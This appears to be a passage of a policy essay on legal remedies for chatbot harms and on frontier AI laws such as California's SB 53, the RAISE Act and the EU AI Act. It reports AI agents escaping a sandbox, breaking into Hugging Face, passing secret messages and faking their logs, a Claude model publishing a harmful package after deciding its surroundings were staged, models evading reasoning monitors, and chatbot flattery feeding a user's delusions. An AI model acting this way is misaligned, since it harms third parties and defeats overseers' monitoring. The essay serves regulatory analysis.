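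Several of the proposals apply directly to chatbots. A court could ban replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, limit what a chatbot remembers between sessions, or require a version without human-like mannerisms as the default for minors. Compliance with the last requirement is easy to check if it means removing a voice or a name, but much harder if it means the model must never sound fond of anyone.

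### Blocking one user's account

A court can also order a developer to cut off a person who is using its product to hurt somebody, without requiring changes to the product itself. On 13 April 2026, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account suspended. The order came in the case of the woman who alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he harassed her.

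According to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), written by her lawyers at Edelson PC, OpenAI closed the man's account in August 2025 after its systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company upheld that decision on appeal, reversed it the next day and apologised to him for the inconvenience. In November the woman reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and then, on 8 April, ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him from jail to a hospital.

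Besides a suspension, she asked that OpenAI make sure he had no new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn anyone else his chats threatened, and hand over the logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Kahn kept the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and gave OpenAI four days to send the logs to her lawyers. OpenAI had already suspended the account on the day it says it first learned of the situation, so the order mainly stopped the company from reversing its decision again.

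A court ordered OpenAI to cut off a man's ChatGPT access for three weeks, though he was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh asks whether a judge could equally cut someone off from Gmail. OpenAI raised a similar point in court, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI is free to close an account by choice, but a court that orders it to do so is restricting someone's access to speech. Volokh allows that an emergency order may be justifiable when another court has found the person seriously ill. That seems right for three weeks, though a permanent ban would need a hearing at which the man could respond.

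OpenAI can block an account quickly and easily prove that it has complied. But blocking an account doesn't change the model, so another user with similar delusions could get the same encouragement from ChatGPT. The man could also switch to a rival's chatbot the same day.

The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that the plaintiff wants a court to make OpenAI stop offering therapy through ChatGPT, prevent it from writing diagnostic reports on identifiable people, and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. The ban on diagnostic reports is the most promising because it addresses what happened to her, and a tester can check compliance by requesting 500 such reports and counting how many the model writes. A ban on "therapy" could cut off people who find these conversations helpful, and would leave OpenAI unsure which sympathetic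 conversations count as treatment.

A limit on the volume of output might also help. In her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she stresses how quickly the man could produce long, authoritative-looking documents with GPT-4o. Chapman and colleagues found such limits in earlier settlements. Thomson Reuters, for example, agreed to restrict how many results its people-search tool would return.

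### Barring minors and withdrawing a version

Under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI chose to ban under-18s from open-ended conversations. A court could order the same ban. Such a ban eliminates the risk for the teenagers the company identifies, and nobody has to work out why the model behaves as it does.

How well the ban works depends on how accurate the age check is. If an assistant with a million users aged 16 and 17 met the 10% target in the Meta settlement, as many as 100,000 of them could still get the adult version. The targets that PPC Land lists limit how many teenagers pass as adults, but not how many adults Meta mistakes for teenagers. Chapman and colleagues recommend measuring both errors. Mistaking adults for teenagers matters more for an assistant that people use at work than for an app where they look at photographs.

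A court could instead order the developer to withdraw a version of its model. This remedy is fast, as OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update showed, and anyone can check which version is available. But an older model has faults too. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions less often than GPT-4o but rarely discouraged harm, so ordering a return to it would replace one danger with another. Other companies may also have built products on the withdrawn version, and if the developer has released the weights for download, no order can bring back the copies.

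### Retraining, and why the cause may survive

An order to retrain has a rough precedent. When the Federal Trade Commission settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, it required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Chapman and colleagues trace this remedy to the commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. They concede that it is technically hard to confirm that a company has destroyed its data and every model derived from it.

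Deletion suits cases in which the company obtained the data unlawfully, but flattery doesn't usually come from such data. In a case like GPT-4o's, a court could instead forbid the company from using thumbs-up ratings to reward answers in training. An auditor could check compliance by reading the training code. The flattery might still return, because the people who rate answers for the main reward signal can also prefer agreeable ones.

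The court would then be tempted to order the result it wants, such as half as much flattery. Federal courts have to describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, so the order would need a measure of flattery and a numerical target. The developer would train the model until it met the target, but the measured flattery could fall without the behaviour changing very much.

Google described something like this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), though it is only an analogy, since it happened in a training run and no court was involved. Google was penalising a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would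 have seen a large improvement but missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without intending to hide them. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training will reinforce either. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

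An order against visible flattery could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the auditor measures the share of replies that contain open praise, and it falls from 40% to 15% after retraining. The model may have stopped calling business plans brilliant but still endorse bad ones in a more sober tone, which users might trust more. The auditor would do better to measure the agreement itself by submitting the same weak plan as an enthusiastic owner and as a sceptical investor, then comparing the model's verdicts. The developer should not see the test questions beforehand, because it could train on them.

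### Testing by outsiders

Meta's auditor will mostly examine whether features work and how accurately software guesses ages. An auditor of an AI model would have to run the model, and would need many conversations to learn anything about rare failures. If an order allows a dangerous reply in no more than 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a model exactly at that limit has about a 90% chance of producing none in 100 test conversations. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the auditor needs roughly 3,000 conversations in a row with no dangerous reply. At 300 messages each, that is 900,000 messages. Simulated users make this feasible, but the auditor would have to repeat the test for every new version, and the result means little if the model can detect that it is being tested.

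For this reason, Chapman and colleagues would tie audits to the company's product cycle. They also want companies to keep some users on the old design for at least 12 months, so that an auditor can see the long-term effect of a change. With a chatbot, those users would stay on the previous model. Comparing them with other users would provide valuable evidence about dependence, but keeping them on the older model would be hard to defend if it were more dangerous.

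Chapman and colleagues' most useful idea for AI may be mandatory measurement. They report that some companies, wary of giving plaintiffs evidence, have cut their internal research or had lawyers warn their staff off certain topics. If a consent judgment requires a developer to measure how much its model flatters users and report the results, the developer can no longer avoid creating evidence by not doing the research. Chapman and colleagues would also make companies record why they rejected a safer design, which is the evidence that families suing over a chatbot find hardest to get. Because such a scheme needs years of supervision, Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to run it.

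A consent judgment could also cover tests inside the company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, adopted after the Hugging Face break-in, is a company policy that it can drop at any time. If California's suit ended in a consent judgment containing the same rule, OpenAI would need the court's permission to change the rule and could face contempt proceedings for ignoring it.

An order binds only the company in court, so a developer that complies might lose customers to a rival whose model still flatters them. The states tried to address this by linking Meta's limits to those of its rivals, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers wondered how likely the link was to take effect.

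### When the harm is larger than the company

A developer's assets limit how much it can pay in damages. That limit hardly matters for a $50 million break-in, but a catastrophe could cause far more harm than the developer could pay for.

Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most 0.1% of that, or $0.5 billion a year. Other people bear the rest of the expected harm, which is at least $9.5 billion a year, or 95% of the total.

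Now suppose a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save the public $5 billion a year on average, but would save the developer at most $0.25 billion. A developer that cared only about money would reject it. The developer would save even that $0.25 billion only if courts could still collect damages after a $10 trillion disaster.

Because no one could collect damages after an AI catastrophe, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been much worse. Weil would allow these damages without the malice that courts normally require, because their purpose would be to make the developer pay for the risk it took.

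In the example, punitive damages would have to make up the missing $9.5 billion a year. If such near misses led to a judgment once every two years on average, each judgment would need to include about $19 billion in punitive damages, a little more than the whole Meta settlement. If they came once a century, each would need to include $950 billion, which the developer doesn't have. The method stops working when near misses are rarer than about one in 53 years. It also requires that the smaller accidents have the same causes as the large one. Otherwise, a developer that can cheaply prevent the small ones will do so without reducing the large risk.

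The Supreme Court has made such awards difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face sued and proved losses of $20 million, $19 billion in punitive damages would be 950 times as much. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives Weil some support, because the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly on the ground that the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) made clear that the potential harm must be to the plaintiff, and in Weil's cases the harm is mostly to people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

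A more practical objection is that someone has to estimate the probability of harm, given here as 0.1%. If one expert puts it at 0.01% and another at 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion a year or $100 billion, and a jury has no good way to choose between them. A regulator might make a better estimate, but a regulator that understood the risk well enough to price it could probably order the precaution directly.

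Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect the company before anything goes wrong and to charge more for careless testing. But a policy might cover only a small part of the harm. With $1 trillion of cover, the expected payout in the example is $1 billion a year, still only a tenth of the expected harm, and insurers probably could not provide even that much cover. The United States already requires the owners of nuclear power stations to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but together these cover only about $16 billion for one accident, and the law limits the owners' liability to that amount. If AI developers had to buy cover that nobody would sell, the rule would amount to a ban. Some supporters of compulsory insurance would accept that for the most dangerous models, but an opponent could fairly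 reply that a legislature should decide on a ban openly.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

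In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed the court's approval. The K.G.M. jury awarded $6 million to one plaintiff, so five such awards would use up nearly all the proceeds, even before lenders and other creditors took their share. Bankruptcy also pauses most private suits against the company. Because Google can pay damages, the families' lawyers had good reason to sue it alongside Character.AI.

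Orders about conduct can survive a bankruptcy better than claims for money. American law generally lets state regulators go on enforcing consumer-protection rules against a bankrupt company, but they can collect damages only through the bankruptcy process. In Character.AI's case, state regulators concentrated on the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company says that adults' data will move to the buyer with the service, but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

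That keeps the buyer from getting the teenagers' old conversations, but it doesn't stop the buyer from letting teenagers have open-ended chats again. The ban on those chats was only company policy, so the buyer can drop it. If a court had entered the ban as part of a consent judgment that also bound whoever took over the business, the buyer would have had to keep it.

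## What laws written for frontier AI add

A consent judgment requires a lawsuit, and much of what went wrong inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in gave no outsider grounds to sue. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that apply to developers of the most powerful models even if nobody has been harmed. As Mission Local recounts, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires neither.

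### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the law's heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment changed that law to define large developers by revenue as well.

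The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, as Sadeddine and colleagues note. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach, so the EU law is the only one of the three that lets regulators consider directly what a model can do.

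Computing power is a convenient trigger because the developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it's a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The revenue test is also weak, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train an enormous model and have few duties under California's law beyond reporting incidents. A small companion service such as Character.AI would probably fall below both thresholds.

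| Law | Status | Model threshold | Developer threshold | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Probably much as in California |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None | Partly, if the developer puts the model on the market |

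### What they require and which gaps they fill

A large developer in California must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. None of the four social media tools has a counterpart to that last duty.

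The framework is similar to the Children's Code standard that makes a service uphold its own policies, in that the company writes the rules and the state can enforce them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until security improved (Fortune (2026)). If a developer's published framework promises such a pause, continuing the work breaks California law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

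A developer can also protect itself by promising little or writing vaguely. The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The EU law gives developers less discretion. They must evaluate systemic-risk models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

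| Duty | Gap in the older tools | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No law required a developer to plan for dangerous behaviour before release | The developer chooses its own standards |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Design codes and app-store rules need an outside user | The developer makes the assessment, and the public doesn't see it |
| Incident reports | A victim may never learn whose agent attacked it | Most American categories require death or injury |
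| Whistleblower protection | The evidence sits in private records | California's new protection covers only some employees |
| Model evaluation (EU) | The ICO could judge Snap's paperwork without testing its bot | A model may behave differently in a test |

The American laws barely cover harm done in conversation. In California, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. If an assistant flattered 200 people into psychosis over a year, its developer could treat these as 200 separate incidents with one victim each, and would not have to mention them in its framework. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU Act does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but this refers to the strategic manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which does not describe the case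 of the engineer whose assistant praised his theory of gravity.

The whistleblower rules are also narrower than they sound. SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a programmer on another team who finds agents' secret messages in a log may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is a bit strong, since the safety staff SB 53 does protect are the people most likely to know about a problem. California's general law also protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a crime or a breach of regulations, but that may not help if an alarming incident breaks no law.

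### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office could be wrong, and the statute's wording is more open to argument than its answer suggests.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories apply only if there is actual harm, such as a death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

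KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* leaves out this category and describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The emergency office had given its view more than two weeks earlier. The remaining obstacle is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena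 think is the hardest condition to meet, since a break-in with limited financial losses falls far short of 50 deaths. One could answer that agents able to escape a test, hide their actions and enter another company's servers show a greater risk of something much worse. That argument is reasonable, but a developer deciding whether to report itself has little reason to accept it.

New York's law could not have applied in July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version that March, but according to Davis Polk it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the same thing happened in July 2027, OpenAI would face the same uncertain definition, and any report would be due within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

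The EU's AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That probably rules out the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The Act may cover GPT-5.6 Sol if European customers could already use it. Even then, it defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of the datasets might meet that test if they contained Europeans' personal data. The EU rules still offer a better case for reporting than California's, at least for Sol, because the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a covered model. But the Commission could not fine anyone over these duties until its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

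A report in late July would have told officials little beyond what OpenAI announced anyway. An earlier report could have been more useful, because a state official who learned in June of the agents' first escape in May could at least have asked what the company was doing about it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It might have, although that bill also tied its reports to an increased risk of very serious harm.

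OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident. It might not cover the escape in May, when the agents got past only OpenAI's own controls, or a model that submits malicious code to a public project without stealing anything.

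The duty to monitor may be the best part of OpenAI's proposal, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look for incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 past tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026)). The earliest was in April, but a reporting deadline of this kind could not have started then because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the incident.

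Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of anything that changes officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards. They would accept slower, periodic reports for most events. They also want officials to be able to demand details, since the current laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Their test is vaguer than a list of injuries, so a regulator would have to publish examples of what counts. That uncertainty seems tolerable for a short report to a state office.

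### When the developer supplies the evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and officials then check those disclosures. So far, the state has done more trusting than checking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

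In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an unusually thorough outside check that no American law required. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

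If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that should reassure a regulator only until the company builds a more capable one. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The public version of the report left out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A law that requires companies to publish their assessments would not, on its own, have made those examples public.

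When a company grants access voluntarily, it also sets the conditions. For the review of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed irregularities in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which would be among the first questions a court would ask in a negligence case.

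Even an auditor with full access has to deal with models that notice when someone is testing them. In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card, or technical report, for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which it said the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), which quotes the document, Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good test results, which every one of these laws relies on, are therefore weaker evidence than they were for earlier models, although this doesn't prove that Astra behaves worse in real use.

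A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay". It then concluded that its surroundings were staged and went ahead. The package ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. So a developer can't solve the problem just by making tests more realistic if the model then mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

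A model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test. An auditor could therefore read the logs of a developer's internal agents, as Anthropic did with its old evaluation runs, and look for the behaviour that the tests were meant to provoke. If an agent disables monitoring during routine programming but never in an evaluation, that difference is a warning sign. SB 53 requires companies to provide summaries of internal risk, but not to hand over such logs. The summaries cover "any assessment" the company makes, and Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties of this kind reward a company for skipping the assessment unless the law sets a minimum standard for it.

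### The argument over federal rules

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By late June, executives who had backed President Trump's promise to deregulate AI were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

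Outsiders can't apply the five questions to the framework because in November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about it. The access also comes before a model is released, so the framework doesn't obviously cover a model that its developer never plans to sell, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In a November 2026 essay, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

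These proposals address what SB 53 lacks. An evaluator working inside the laboratory could see the logs and the withheld examples, and legal power over training would apply before there is any product. The proposals would do little about flattery, dependence or anything else that harms people one at a time.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same charge in August, which Fortune (2026) described as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable in general, because large companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups can't, and the government would probably rely on the same few companies for advice about what counts as dangerous. But a revenue threshold like California's exempts small developers, and a compulsory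 wait before using a stronger model would burden the leading laboratories most, because they have the strongest models. Whether outside evaluators would have caught the July escape sooner also doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

### Whether Congress has overridden the states

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Center for American Progress). That December, Trump ordered officials to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws. The order told them not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, but this exemption applied only to their recommendation. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

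Several drafts have followed. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The proposal has no child-safety provisions. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wants those in a separate bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival package would combine an override with the Kids Online Safety Act. Her office told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption" of laws on AI or child safety (*Scoop*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, while creating a federal duty to design against catastrophic risks and a power to block unsafe models. No text was public at the time, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington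 block unsafe models* (2026).

Congress has not enacted an override of state AI laws, so there is no enacted exemption for child-safety laws. The drafts suggest that an override of laws on AI development would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act but probably leave most child-safety laws in place, even if it didn't name them.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes three bills that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. AB 226 replaces the design code that NetChoice had challenged in court with a similar but stricter one. AB 1709 bans addictive features on covered platforms for under-16s. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue.

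If Congress overrode the state frontier laws but left the child-safety laws in place, the main state statutes on AI would be a design code, rules for companion bots and age checks in app stores. A state could require a company to have an auditor check how its chatbot talks to a 15-year-old, but could not require it to report that its agents had escaped. Attorneys general would have to pursue such failures through consumer protection and nuisance law, as California is doing now, provided the federal bill left those laws alone too. They would also have a strong incentive to present every AI danger as a danger to children, which would not help adults such as the 38-year-old engineer.

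The effect of overriding state laws would depend on what Congress put in their place. The September draft's power to block a release would go well beyond anything in SB 53. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, is the best framework for frontier safety so far, but would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. It is sensible to judge any of these bills this way, because replacing state laws does little good if the federal duties are weak or nobody has the staff to enforce them.

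Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the change, though a federal standard is possible. On 7 December, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *RTFB*). Both bills concern how companies develop AI, so a federal override like the one in the House draft would probably block them while leaving the new design code in force.
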